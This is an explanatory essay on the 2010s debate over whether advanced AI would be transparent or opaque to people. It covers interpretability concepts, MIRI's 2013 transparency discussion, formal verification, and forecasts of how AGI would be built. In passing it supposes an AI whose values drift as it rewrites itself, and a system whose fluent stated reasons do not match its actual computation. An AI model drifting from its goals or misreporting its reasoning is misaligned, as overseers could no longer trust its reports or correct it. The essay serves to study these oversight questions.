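# Opaque or transparent AI: the 2010s debate over whether people would understand advanced systems

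## What it means for an AI system to be transparent or opaque

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most of the intellectual tasks people can. During the 2010s, researchers and writers who worried about the long-term risks of AI disagreed about whether such a system would be easier or harder to understand than a deep neural network, the kind of program behind most of that decade's advances in AI. Some expected AGI to be based on a theory of reasoning that its makers could understand. Others expected it to be trained on large amounts of data and to be about as hard to understand as a brain. The answer affected which dangers were likely and which research was worth doing.

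A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the results and passes the total to the next layer. Deep learning means training a network with many layers. A procedure repeatedly feeds in data, compares the network's output with the right answer and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The final weights determine what the network does, but no programmer chooses them. In symbolic AI, by contrast, the knowledge and rules are explicit statements that people usually write by hand.

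A black box is a system that people know only by its inputs and outputs. With a white box, they can also inspect the internals. Some writers add that people must understand what they find there, which causes confusion because people can inspect a system without understanding it. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit concerned with AGI, relays a warning that some "technically transparent" systems are so complex that they might as well be black boxes. The post adds that an emulation of a human brain would also be mostly a black box, even if every bit of it were in searchable storage.

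### Access and understanding

Access to an AI system means being able to read, copy, run and change its internal state. Understanding it means being able to explain why it acts as it does and to predict what it will do in new cases.

Suppose a bank lends to anyone who earns at least £30,000 a year and has missed no payment in the past two years, and refuses everyone else. Anyone who reads this rule can see why an applicant with a clean record who earns £25,000 was refused, and can work out what the bank will decide for any future applicant.

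Now suppose the bank trains a small network instead. The network takes ten inputs (income, missed payments, age of accounts and so on), feeds them to 100 hidden units, which sit between input and output, and combines the results into one output. Hidden unit *j* computes

h_j = max(0, w_j1·x_1 + … + w_j10·x_10 + b_j)

where the x's are the applicant's data, the w's are the unit's ten weights and b_j is a constant that training also sets. The output is

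y = v_1·h_1 + … + v_100·h_100 + c

and the bank lends if y is above zero. Training therefore has to set 1,000 weights into the hidden units, 100 constants, 100 weights into the output and one last constant:

1,000 + 100 + 100 + 1 = 1,201 parameters.

All 1,201 numbers fit on a few sheets of paper. A clerk with a calculator, at ten seconds a multiplication, would need about three hours to do the 1,100 multiplications for one application, and would reach the same decision as the computer. The clerk still could not tell the applicant the reason for it. No single weight means "income too low". The effect of any one weight depends on the other nine going into the same unit, on whether that unit's total is above zero, and on how heavily the output counts the unit.

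With full access, the bank can rerun the network with higher and higher incomes until the refusal turns into an approval, and tell the applicant how much more would have been enough. The Cambridge researcher Adrian Weller (2017), in *Transparency*, describes such counterfactual explanations as a way to give people something they can act on. But the answer covers only one applicant. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) borrows a tougher standard from the physicist Richard Feynman: can anyone say something about how an artificial network will behave without simulating it in detail? The clerk cannot do this, because the bank has to run the network again for each new applicant.

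AlexNet, a neural network that labels photographs, has over 60 million weights. Reading them at one a second, day and night, would take nearly two years. The computer scientist Jason Yosinski told Aaron Bornstein, for a 2016 article in the magazine Nautilus, that anyone claiming some understanding of the network would need some understanding of those 60 million numbers.

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) gave reasons to doubt that a network has a shorter description people could use to understand it. Three rules are enough to play noughts and crosses without losing, but nobody has found such a list for Go, and any handful of good rules leaves out most of the game. A network that recognises many kinds of object has to store facts about the world (balloons are rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them), which can't be compressed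 into a few rules. Researchers had shrunk image-recognition networks to about 100,000 parameters, but the small versions were no easier to understand than the big ones.

This is a good argument against a complete account that fits in one person's head, but a weaker one against partial accounts. Weller mentions a classifier that might reliably separate wolves from huskies in test photographs by relying on snow in the background. Knowing this is enough to draw the useful conclusion that the classifier will go wrong when the backgrounds change, even without a compact theory of the whole network.

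A hospital case shows why transparency can matter. According to Nautilus, a team at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center trained several kinds of model to identify low-risk pneumonia patients who could be treated outside the hospital. The neural networks were the most accurate. Another method produced readable rules, and doctors found that one of them would send home patients with asthma, who are especially vulnerable. The hospital's policy was to put these patients in intensive care, where they did so well that the records made asthma look protective. Rich Caruana and colleagues, who reported the case, were certain that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, but they inferred this from the shared data. Doctors could not have found the pattern by reading the networks' weights.

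How transparent a system is depends on its size as well as its type. Lipton argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that a long enough list of rules, or a deep enough decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions), can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Three years earlier, MIRI had suggested that a logical system of 200 rules might be clearer than a probabilistic model with 200 nodes, but left open whether the same would be true with 100,000 of each.

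### Three questions about transparency

In the 2010s, the question of whether AGI would be transparent could mean any of three things: whether its designers would understand its design, whether people could understand the trained system by inspecting it, or whether the system could truthfully report its own reasons. The debate often merged these questions, though a system could be transparent in one sense and opaque in another.

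Lillicrap and Kording note that fewer than 100 lines of code define an image-recognition network and the way it learns, and that the students they teach this code to come away understanding it. Yet neither the two researchers nor anyone they know can say how the trained network tells a cat from a dog. Six years later, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) similarly reports that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Lipton argued that people do not understand deep learning's training methods either, since nobody can guarantee in advance that they will succeed on a new problem. His view is compatible with Lillicrap and Kording's claim that the code can be understood, because a programmer may know what every line of a training program does and still be unable to prove what the training will produce.

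Who counts as "the designers" also matters. In his 2020 essay *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment*, the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan wrote that he wanted developers to understand their systems at the level of mechanism. A critic replied that engineers build laptops to be understandable, and that civilisation as a whole does understand them. But the critic would have been shocked to meet any one person who could follow the loading of a web page down to the logic gates.

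The opposite case, a system that nobody designed but somebody later explained, predates deep learning. In 1996, Adrian Thompson of Sussex University used software to evolve a circuit that could tell two audio tones apart, Nautilus reports. After shuffling components thousands of times, the software produced a circuit with fewer parts than any engineer would have used. Several parts had no physical connection to the rest, but the circuit did not work without them. Thompson examined the circuit and found that it relied on faint electromagnetic interference between neighbouring components. This also explains why the same layout failed with another batch of components or at a different temperature.

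Researchers at IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, report a more systematic success with a method called MIPS. It trains a small network on a task, prunes it, converts it into a machine with a finite number of states and then turns that machine into readable program code. Thompson's circuit and these networks are tiny compared with AlexNet, so they show only that inspection after the fact can work.

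Thompson's circuit could not report anything about itself, however well he understood it. People give reasons for their decisions all the time, but Lipton thinks these reasons, though they may be useful, are unlikely to clarify how brains work. A machine that answers in fluent sentences could therefore seem transparent even if its stated reasons had little to do with its computation. This worry became practical once language models began to write out their reasoning before answering. Fluency is not evidence for or against the accuracy of the stated reasons, so someone has to check them against the mechanism, or at least against how the system behaves when the supposed reason is absent.

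### Mechanisms and explanations

Lipton distinguished transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which is whatever else people can learn from the model without necessarily learning how it works. He divided transparency into three levels. A model is simulatable if a person can take in the whole model and step through its calculations in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand the learning procedure well enough to prove things about it, such as that it will settle on a single solution. The bank's network is barely simulatable, if three hours counts as a reasonable time, and it is not decomposable. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by these levels and calls interpretability an ill-defined concept.

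Filan wanted something more demanding for AGI. He aimed to extract pseudocode from a trained network, meaning a readable outline of the algorithm the network carries out. He set out this aim in *Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning*, a post that the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley announced in June 2018. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a 2024 review of the field that now pursues this aim, also calls for a description as explicit as pseudocode, and contrasts it with methods that only relate inputs to outputs.

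An algorithm is mechanistically transparent if people know the steps by which it will handle any input, and interpretable if they can get an intelligible account of why it gave a particular output. A traditional chess program is mechanistically transparent because its programmers know exactly how it searches through moves and replies. But if you ask why it moved the rook, the answer is that the move scored best out of an enormous number of lines, which teaches you little about chess. A human player can tell you she wanted to open a file against your king, which is a much better explanation even though nobody knows the mechanism that produced her move.

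*One Way to Think About ML Transparency* offers a practical test. A person studies an algorithm for a few hours, then tries to run it using only a pen and a blank sheet of paper. Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses moves in a game by sampling many possible continuations, passes because the person would know what to do, even though doing it by hand would take ages. A neural network's weight matrices fail because the person would have nothing to remember except the numbers.

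Readers found gaps in the test. A large decision tree also fails it, although many people call decision trees interpretable. And a person who had the training data, and had learned the training procedure and the recipe for the random starting values, could in principle retrain the same network on paper. The author replied that this would make the training procedure transparent but leave the trained model as obscure as before. That seems right, and it is another case of the gap between design and product.

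### Transparent to whom, and for what

So far, the person trying to understand the system has been a developer, a doctor or a patient clerk. Weller distinguishes eight types of transparency by audience and purpose, and his main point is that each may need a different kind of explanation.

| Audience | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Developer | See how the system works, to debug or improve it |
| User | Predict what the system might do in unforeseen circumstances, and come to trust it |
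| Society at large | Learn the system's strengths and limits, and overcome a reasonable fear of the unknown |
| User | Check and challenge one decision, such as a refusal of credit |
| Expert or regulator | Audit a decision in detail, particularly after something goes wrong |
| Safety testers | Monitor the system and test it against standards |
| User | Feel comfortable enough to keep using the system |
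| User | Take some action, such as buying a recommended product |

In the last two rows, the explanation is given to the user but benefits whoever deployed the system, so it need not inform anyone. Weller recalls an experiment in which researchers tried to jump the queue at a busy library photocopier. Asking without giving a reason worked 60% of the time. Saying they were in a rush raised this to 94%, and saying they had to make copies, which is not a real reason, raised it to 93%. A user's satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that an explanation is faithful, by which Weller means that it conveys a true understanding and hides no important detail.

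In *The infrastructure of life 2*, the roboticist Alan Winfield (2017) uses the example of a care robot. Its user should be able to ask "why did you just do that?" and get an intelligible reply. Safety certifiers need technical details, and accident investigators need to trace the internal process that led to the accident. A robot could satisfy its user with plausible answers even if investigators had no way to trace that process.

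Openness also has drawbacks. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, cited interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression, a simple statistical model. Lipton points out that borrowers can game the resulting scores, for example by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before, which doesn't improve their ability to repay.

Weller also warns against treating transparency as an end in itself. If a driverless car passes safety tests of the kind used for aircraft autopilots, and accidents are extremely rare in practice, it may make sense to let it drive even though nobody fully understands it. Applying that argument to AGI requires tests that resemble the conditions of use, and Filan doubted that developers would have them. The real world is hard to simulate, and a capable system may change the situations it later meets. He wanted developers to be able to tell, before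 deployment, whether their system had the cognitive ability to cause human extinction and whether it might try. Only the developers would need to understand the system for this purpose, since a catastrophe would presumably be bad for them too. He agreed with the objection that everyone with a stake should understand it, but said he did not know how to achieve that without first making systems transparent to their developers.

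## Early expectations: can intelligence be built from principles people understand? (to August 2013)

How well developers could ever understand an AGI depends partly on what intelligence is. If it rests on a few principles, people could learn them and build from them, but if it is a large collection of unrelated techniques, nobody may be able to keep track of the whole. Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010), in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, treated the intelligibility of intelligence as a quantity that forecasters could try to estimate. They defined intelligence as highly intelligible if efficient algorithms for it follow from simple general principles of the kind found in physics, and as barely intelligible if every such algorithm has to be a collection of solutions to special cases.

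They quoted John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, for the high end. He thought human-level AI might take "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects", with the Manhattan Project part coming after the breakthroughs. For the low end, they cited the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby and the picture of the mind as a Swiss army knife, a set of separate tools suited to our ancestors' surroundings.

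MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and economist Robin Hanson had already argued about this in 2008. Yudkowsky asked how much of the AI problem "compresses to large insights" and how much is unavoidable detail. Part of his case was that evolution had thrown the human brain together and left plenty of room for improvement. Hanson objected that this doesn't show how much of a mind is architecture and how much is accumulated content, or how easily anyone will find the improvements. He said he could tell that a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. Yudkowsky then listed his positions without defending them. He wrote that intelligence is mostly architecture and that architecture is mostly deep insight. His model example was the Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it.

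### Six forecasts from one variable

Salamon and her co-authors thought that many disputes about the future of AI came down to different estimates of intelligibility. If intelligibility was high, they expected human-level AI to come from a conceptual breakthrough, rather than from gradually adding hardware or special-purpose hacks, and therefore to arrive with little warning. If the breakthrough came from neuroscience, they expected researchers to understand why the brain works and build something inspired by it before they could achieve whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain detailed enough to behave as that brain would.

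Another forecast was that AIs above the human level would have a large advantage over people in designing still better algorithms, so their intelligence might grow rather suddenly once they passed that level. I. J. Good had already suggested in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter and would then leave people far behind, as Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues recall in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The last forecast was that people might understand intelligence well enough to design architectures transparent enough for demonstrably safe AIs, even far above the human level.

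If intelligibility is low, the forecasts reverse. Progress would be gradual and rely on black-box technologies. Developers would copy heuristics from the brain, because repeating evolution's search for a brain would take too much computation. The resulting systems would be too complicated to prove things about or to control in advance.

On these forecasts, if people could prove an AI safe, they would get little warning before it arrived and little time afterwards, whereas they would at least see it coming in a world where nobody can prove anything. Anyone who wanted both warning and proof would have to hope that some of the forecasts could hold without the others, which is possible. The list allows for simple principles that yield a transparent system and for a pile of tricks that yields an opaque one, but not for a simple learning method that produces a system nobody can understand.

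### The evidence for simple principles

The paper's own theoretical evidence includes that missing case. Mathematicians have described learning algorithms that, given infinite computing power and unlimited data, predict any source at least as well as any other computable predictor. Such an algorithm fits in 100 lines of Python, which Salamon and colleagues took as a sign that AI design has at least some intelligible structure. But, as with image-recognition networks, people who understood the code would still not understand what the program learns, which may be as complicated as the data.

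The infinite computing power is a problem too, as the paper concedes. A related algorithm, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published in 2002, searches for fast solutions to a whole class of problems. Its running time T satisfies

T ≤ 5·t + C

where t is the shortest running time that a given system of proof can guarantee for any algorithm for that class, and C is a constant that depends on the class. A factor of five is excellent, but C is impractically large. If t were one second and C were 10²⁰ seconds (an invented figure), the guarantee would be good for an answer within about three trillion years. Short, general algorithms exist, then, but this leaves open whether any of them is also efficient enough to use.

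The "No Free Lunch" theorems imply that no learner is better than another when averaged over all possible problems. Suppose a learner sees three binary digits and must guess the fourth. Of the 16 possible four-digit strings, a learner that always repeats the third digit is right on 8, and so is one that always picks the opposite. Neither is better until something is known about which strings tend to occur. Salamon and her co-authors inferred that if one kind of intelligence does help with many tasks, those tasks must share some regularity that it exploits, so the theorems need not rule out general intelligence. Whether intelligence has a compact theory then depends partly on how orderly the world is. They also inferred from a theorem by Manuel Blum that the fastest way to predict the outcome of some physical processes may be to let them run. That limits what any mind can foresee, but a mind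 could fall well short of foreseeing everything and still be an AGI.

They looked to animals for evidence. If intelligence is intelligible, evolution should be able to make a more intelligent animal by adding copies of existing brain structures, much as engineers make a faster parallel computer by adding circuits of a fixed design. If it is a collection of tricks, no simple mutation should help much, just as no simple edit to the first half of the Manhattan phone book produces the numbers in the second half. Brain size does correlate with intelligence among humans, among rats and across species. Complex learning also evolved separately in crows, parrots, elephants, primates, and octopuses and their relatives, which suggests that it evolves fairly easily once an animal has a simple nervous system. The paper adds Hanson's caution that nervous systems may have needed a freak coincidence, which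 we would find in our past however unlikely it was, because we would not be here otherwise.

Neither finding shows that people could understand the result. We would also expect more of the same structure to produce more intelligence if AI progressed through the gradual addition of hardware, which the paper treats as the alternative to a conceptual breakthrough. And evolution can easily find things that people struggle to explain, as simulated evolution did with Thompson's circuit. Convergent evolution is therefore evidence of how hard intelligence is to find by search, but not of how hard it is to explain in a theory.

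The paper says the rest of the evidence points both ways. Human brains are excellent at seeing and navigating but poor at long mental arithmetic, which suggests that specific abilities evolve more easily than general thinking skill, though people can use specific abilities for general purposes (they use mental images to handle abstract ideas, for example). Cultures have become more effective through general inventions such as the scientific method and markets, and also through potato farming, plastics and Arabic numerals. AI research has advanced through general structures such as Bayesian decision networks, and also through special-case tricks. The paper's example of a trick is PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, but PageRank could also be called a simple principle, since its central idea is that a page matters if pages that matter link to it. If people can't agree which advances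 count as tricks, they can't use the history of AI research to settle how much of intelligence consists of tricks.

Salamon and her co-authors concluded that this evidence "weakly" favours intelligibility and is "extremely preliminary". They hoped for better evidence from research on animal intelligence, measurements of how useful various cultural innovations have been, and practical approximations to universal learning algorithms. Yudkowsky still held the underlying view much later. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares, maintains that intelligence is intelligible in principle while granting that decades of research show it isn't easy to understand. But even if that is right, it leaves open when people will understand intelligence, and somebody might build an AGI by other means first.

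### Understanding as a condition of safety

Yudkowsky had faith in deep insight, but he did not forecast that AGI would be transparent. In the 2008 debate, the case he feared and treated as the default was an AI built by "researchers with shallow insights". It would improve itself haphazardly, and its values might drift as it did so before freezing permanently. Deep insight was part of the case he wanted, a "Friendly AI" whose goals would remain good for people however much it changed itself.

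Yudkowsky gave his reasons in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), a chapter in an Oxford volume on global catastrophes. No general method can tell whether an arbitrary program does even multiplication. Yet engineers build chips that multiply reliably because, as he put it in a draft of the chapter (Yudkowsky, 2006), they deliberately use designs they can understand. Similarly, a civil engineer needs only one design that she can say would hold a 30-tonne lorry, not a way to predict whether any possible structure would. Yudkowsky compared the early enthusiasts for neural networks to alchemists, who expected gold without being able to say why their reagents should turn lead into gold and not gold into lead. He thought catastrophe could result if researchers accumulated working algorithms without deeply understanding the combined system, but still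 believed it would be friendly.

The argument from arbitrary programs shows why the choice of design matters. The engineer can reject a bridge she can't analyse, but training selects weights that reduce the error, whether or not anyone could analyse them. The argument doesn't show that a trained network is unpredictable, since a network is not an arbitrary program and some of its behaviour may be easy to establish.

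In the chapter, Yudkowsky discussed two opaque methods. Users of a neural network have no idea how it makes its decisions, he wrote, and nobody could easily change that, because the people who had refined the technique weren't thinking about the long-term problem. Evolutionary programming, which breeds programs by random variation and selection, produces code that does what its users asked most of the time under the conditions they tested, but may also do something else. He wanted an AI that could rewrite itself many times and keep exactly the same goal, and neither method offered that. He feared that researchers would end up with mature, powerful techniques that could produce AGI but not a friendly one, and would have to redo three decades of work. His alternative, described at the end of the chapter, was to build AI as "the exact application of an exact art".

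MinibearRex, in *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* reposted another of Yudkowsky's 2008 essays, in which he argued that real progress requires truly understanding what you are trying to make. A commenter disagreed, saying that machine learning routinely produces algorithms that people don't understand and that outperform the alternatives. The commenter was right about capability, even then. But the reply doesn't address the argument about safety, because a method can work even if no one can predict when it will fail.

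### An audit and an aeroplane

The most familiar illustration of the contrast between opaque and transparent methods comes from *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Cambridge University Press published it in July 2014, but it was already circulating in 2013. They imagined a bank that uses machine learning to recommend mortgage applications for approval. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination, and the bank replies that the algorithm isn't given applicants' race. Even so, the approval rate for black applicants has been falling, and when ten apparently equally qualified people apply, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black applicants.

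If the algorithm is a complicated neural network, or the product of simulated evolution, it may be nearly impossible to find out why, or even how, it is doing this. If it is a decision tree or a Bayesian network, an auditor may discover that it uses the addresses of applicants who were born or used to live in poor areas. This thought experiment somewhat overstates the difference. An auditor with full access to the neural network could rerun it with a different address and see whether the decision changed, but would have to suspect addresses first. With a decision tree of reasonable size, the auditor could see that it uses addresses by reading it.

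For AGI, Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued that engineers would have to verify what the system is trying to do, because it would act in situations none of them had pictured and they could not check its behaviour in every setting. The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, could not predict its moves. If they could have, it would have played no better than they did. But they had good reason to expect its moves to lead towards a win, because they knew what it was searching for. Bostrom and Yudkowsky admitted that it sounds odd to vouch for a system without predicting its behaviour, and imagined an engineer who has no idea how his aeroplane will fly, or whether it will flap its wings, but assures everyone that the design is very safe. On this account, an AGI can be unpredictable move by move and still transparent in the respect that matters, if people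 can find and read its goals. A decision tree for mortgages has no goals to find, so its readability is poor evidence that anyone could do this for an AGI.

### The common view in 2013

In a MIRI post of August 2013 on transparency in safety-critical systems, Luke Muehlhauser tried to describe what people in the field commonly believed so that others could criticize it. On this common view, testing a black box gives some confidence that it will behave as intended, and inspecting the inside gives people further ways to check. The view also held that, unfortunately, many of the most useful methods in AI are among the least transparent.

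The argument for looking inside a system is that testing can cover so few of its possible inputs. Muehlhauser quoted Nusser, who had written in 2009 that experts in safety-related fields distrust neural networks, even very accurate ones, because nobody can feasibly prove that they will perform well on all possible combinations of inputs. If each of the ten inputs to the small lending network from the previous section could take just 100 values, there would be 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, possible applications. A computer that tested a billion of them a second would need more than 3,000 years to test them all.

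Muehlhauser had two sources for the tension between capability and transparency. Nusser reported that neural networks and support vector machines (another statistical method for sorting data) predict well but are hard to interpret, while rule systems, decision trees and linear models are easy to interpret but predict less well. Schultz and Cronin had graphed a handful of methods in 2003, and the more "robust" ones, meaning those that were flexible and useful on many kinds of problem, tended to be less transparent. Robustness in this sense is different from accuracy, so the two sources measure capability differently. Muehlhauser admitted that the graph's sample was tiny but thought the trend held more broadly. The pneumonia study fits the trend, since its neural networks were the most accurate models. But so few comparisons can't show that the trade-off is a law, and the computer scientist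 Cynthia Rudin later challenged it.

In the post, Muehlhauser compared three families of methods. He judged machine learning mostly opaque, though researchers had begun to extract readable rules from neural networks and run safety analyses on those rules. These techniques were still primitive in 2013. He considered Bayesian networks clearer, but noted that one with hundreds of nodes that match no human concept may be no more transparent than a large neural network.

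Evolutionary algorithms are opaque for a different reason. They mutate and recombine candidate solutions and keep the ones that score well, without anyone specifying how a solution should work. The resulting programs are often long, with many irrelevant parts attached to the core that solves the problem, and finding that core by hand is laborious and sometimes almost impossible. Muehlhauser also quoted the complaint that the random search doesn't guarantee a good result, but this concerns the search rather than the program it produces. Once the search stops, the program is fixed, and engineers can examine it for as long as they like.

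He treated logical methods, a form of symbolic AI, as the transparent family. Their statements have exact meanings, so an inspector can look for contradictions and trace which statements follow from others. A logical system can also store each piece of data with the assumptions behind it. Some of these systems can be formally verified, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification. Engineers had verified parts of flight controls, railway controls, pacemakers and operating systems this way, and they became particularly interested in verifying hardware after a faulty chip cost Intel $500 million.

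A proof covers only what the specification mentions. A programmer could prove, for example, that a bank's software applies its written lending rule to every possible application. The proof would not show whether the rule is wise or whether applicants report their incomes honestly, and it would rest on the assumption that the computer's memory never fails. John Fox, whom Muehlhauser quoted at length, argued in 1993 that verification is only as good as the specifier's ability to foresee the conditions of use, and that every real system is to some extent open to events that nobody foresaw. Verification is also slow and expensive. CICS was often cited as a major success for formal methods, but its developers applied them to only about a tenth of the system.

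These limits matter more for AGI than for a pacemaker, whose makers can specify a correct heartbeat in advance. For an AGI, Bostrom and Yudkowsky's specification would be something like "the consequences do not harm people", and nobody knew how to write that in logic. A fully readable system might therefore still lack a formal statement of what it should do.

Muehlhauser still concluded from the common view that people who want future AI to be safe can invest disproportionately in transparent methods and in techniques that make opaque methods clearer. MIRI had turned from strategy to technical research at the start of that year, as one speaker explains in Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013).

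### 100,000 rules against 100,000 nodes

Muehlhauser then raised three doubts about this view. One was that a logical system may lose its advantage over a Bayesian network when both grow from 200 rules or nodes to 100,000. The difficulty is in how the rules combine. Someone could read 100,000 rules in about 200 working days at a minute each, but about five billion pairs of those rules might interact, compared with 19,900 pairs among 200 rules, not counting larger groups. The number of pairs grows the same way for a network's nodes. But Muehlhauser suggested that a user can at least query the network for its belief about some X, which may not be possible with the logical system.

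A reader of the MIRI post replied that this works only if some node corresponds exactly to what people mean by X, and if people know which node it is and how they know. With logical rules, one can at least prove that a term means X in a given model and then ask what follows from the rules about X. Another reader pointed out that Bayesian networks can also answer questions that match no single node, such as how probable A is if B is true. That helps when A and B are combinations of things the network has labels for, but if the nodes have no meaning that people recognise, nobody can phrase the question. Labels seem to matter more here than whether a system uses rules or nodes.

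This is relevant to Muehlhauser's next doubt. He questioned whether a method's family predicts its transparency at all, since either kind of system can express a probabilistic model of the world. If each of the 100,000 nodes stands for a yes-or-no fact and depends on three others, each node's table has 2³ = 8 rows, one for each combination of the three. Each row can be written as a logical statement, such as "if the patient smokes, is over 60 and has no fever, the probability of pneumonia is 0.07". Rewriting the whole network this way produces 800,000 logical statements, which puts it in the transparent family without making it any easier to understand.

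Labels for methods can mislead in other ways. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Bill Hibbard complained that Yudkowsky's draft chapter confused reinforcement learning, a general framework for separating an AI's motives from its means of achieving them, with feed-forward neural networks, a specific algorithm. If he was right, a conclusion about those networks doesn't apply to everything built in that framework. A reader of Muehlhauser's post wanted to stop sorting methods into families and define transparency as the ability to write valid proofs of how a system behaves. This definition is precise, but a computer can produce a proof that no person could follow, and a proof of one property may not cover the rest of the system.

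Muehlhauser also asked how much transparency is intrinsic to a system and how much comes from the tools people use to inspect it. He mentioned Iran Air Flight 655, which American forces shot down partly because the display on a warship was unclear. The information was on board, but the crew misread it. Good tools would surely help with 100,000 rules, since a search for "asthma" would bring up the rule that sent asthmatic patients home, if it was there. The same reader who preferred proofs doubted that tools could do this for neural networks. The reader wrote that even the most amazing training tool would still produce a black box unless it also supplied a clear formal model of the network's behaviour, and asked why anyone would then run the network. One answer is that the network may have been the only way to find the model. MIPS later worked this way on a small scale. Another is that partial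 knowledge can be enough to expose a flaw, as with the wolves and huskies.

### Objections to transparency as a goal

Some readers thought the discussion had lost sight of its purpose. One argued that people want safety, and that transparency is only a means to it, which stops helping once a system is complex enough. They suggested it might be better to build systems in layers that each check their own work, or to choose tasks whose results are easy to check. For example, checking that a list is sorted is easier than sorting it. Someone replied that checking layer by layer is what formal verification does, and that it needs access to the system's structure. Someone else said they had never seen a software system that was as easy to verify as to build.

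One reader raised a more unusual objection, that reading the source code makes reviewers worse at their job. Names and comments tell them what a piece of code is for, so they don't test what else it does. Someone might have extended a routine that computed X correctly so that it also computes Y and Z, which it gets wrong 0.01% of the time. The reader proposed that two teams build the same system separately and test each other's version without seeing the code. Each team would then review a scrambled copy of its own program, believing it was the other team's.

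The best answer in the thread used quicksort, a common method for sorting lists. Its running time usually grows in proportion to n·log n for a list of n items, but for rare arrangements it grows with n². For a million items, that is the difference between about 20 million steps and about a trillion. Tests on 1,000 large random lists would almost certainly miss these arrangements, but an attacker who reads the code can construct one and bring the system down. The critic objected that serious testers don't rely on random lists. That is true, but they know which lists to try because people have analysed how quicksort works. He also conceded that nobody knew how to test a novel, abstract and complex system properly from the outside, which is the point that matters most for AGI.

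One reader asked Muehlhauser how sure he was that a transparent program could be powerful enough to be a Friendly AI. If the trade-off between transparency and power held even for the most advanced systems, developers who insisted on transparency would fall behind those who did not, and the first AGI would be opaque even if a transparent one was possible.

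## Designed or trained: competing forecasts of how AGI would be built (from October 2013)

If a developer insists on transparency, how far it falls behind depends on how everyone else builds AGI. Their AGI might be more transparent than deep learning if nobody can build general intelligence without a theory of it. It might be about as opaque if it is built with deep learning. It might be even more opaque if it is larger or more brain-like than earlier networks, or if it has rewritten itself.

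### Three forecasts and who held them

The argument for expecting a transparent AGI is that general reasoning is too hard to find by trial and error. People draw sound conclusions about distant galaxies that they can't check directly, and they seem to use rules of reasoning that also work elsewhere. If an AGI needs such rules and trial and error is bad at finding them, the first people to build one will have worked out the rules beforehand. The claim about trial and error is the weak point, since evolution produced human reasoning without a theory. Programmers also have a practical reason to prefer systems they understand, because such systems are easier to work on. Yudkowsky made this point in a 2013 conversation that MIRI (2014) transcribed, but added that the history of AI gave little cause for hope.

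In the same conversation Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, said the fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". But MIRI wanted principled AGI, built on a theory of reasoning that its designers understand. MIRI acknowledged years later that, before deep learning took off, Yudkowsky had expected approaches that were neither symbolic AI nor neural networks to reach milestones such as mastering Go. This was not a forecast that AGI would be transparent, because a method can outperform neural networks without being any easier to understand.

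The forecast that AGI would be deep learning, or something close to it, had clearer support. Paul Christiano, then at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in 2016 that existing methods might be enough. A 2015 essay on the website Edge was much more sceptical about timing, giving AGI about a 1% chance of arriving within ten years and about 10% within thirty. Its author still expected that researchers would make the first AGIs by cobbling components together, and that many would be "rather opaque 'deep learning' or similar systems".

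The essay also supplies part of the case that AGI would be more opaque than deep learning. Its author guessed that the components would "just barely work together" at first, so engineers would have to understand the interactions as well as the parts. Yudkowsky worried about the AI's concepts. In his example, someone asks an AI what goals it pursued today. There are millions, so they pick one at random, and it is gibberish. The English translation takes five pages because it has to explain every concept the goal refers to. Neither he nor the essayist directly compared AGI with a deep network on this point, so the most pessimistic forecast is an inference from their other remarks.

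Self-modification could also make an AGI easier to describe, although it would leave programmers with code they did not write. Yudkowsky thought a disorganized collection of heuristics might turn itself into an agent with something like beliefs and a utility function, which is a rule that scores outcomes by how much the agent wants them. If so, the result would have a tidier structure than the system people built, even if its contents remained unreadable.

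### The conversation of October 2013

On 27 October 2013, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met three people who had doubts about MIRI's strategy. They were Holden Karnofsky, who co-directed the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, a biophysicist at Stanford who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

Muehlhauser compared MIRI's approach to autopilot design, where engineers who need guarantees about a system's behaviour choose a different architecture from engineers who want to solve the problem with as little design effort as possible. Steinhardt said he was "not as convinced" that developers had to build safety in from the ground up. He thought that the more technical work people did on safety, the later in development they could add it. Building it in from the ground up would need the least technical work but much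 more outreach, because somebody would have to persuade the developers to do it.

Amodei pointed out that perceptual systems already classified things in ways nobody could follow internally. He doubted that an AI would be dangerous just because it used such methods, and suggested that it might come to understand an opaque module and its limitations. He asked Yudkowsky whether he would put a vision system into a Friendly AI if Google released one in ten or twenty years that was about as good as the human visual cortex and similar to a neural network.

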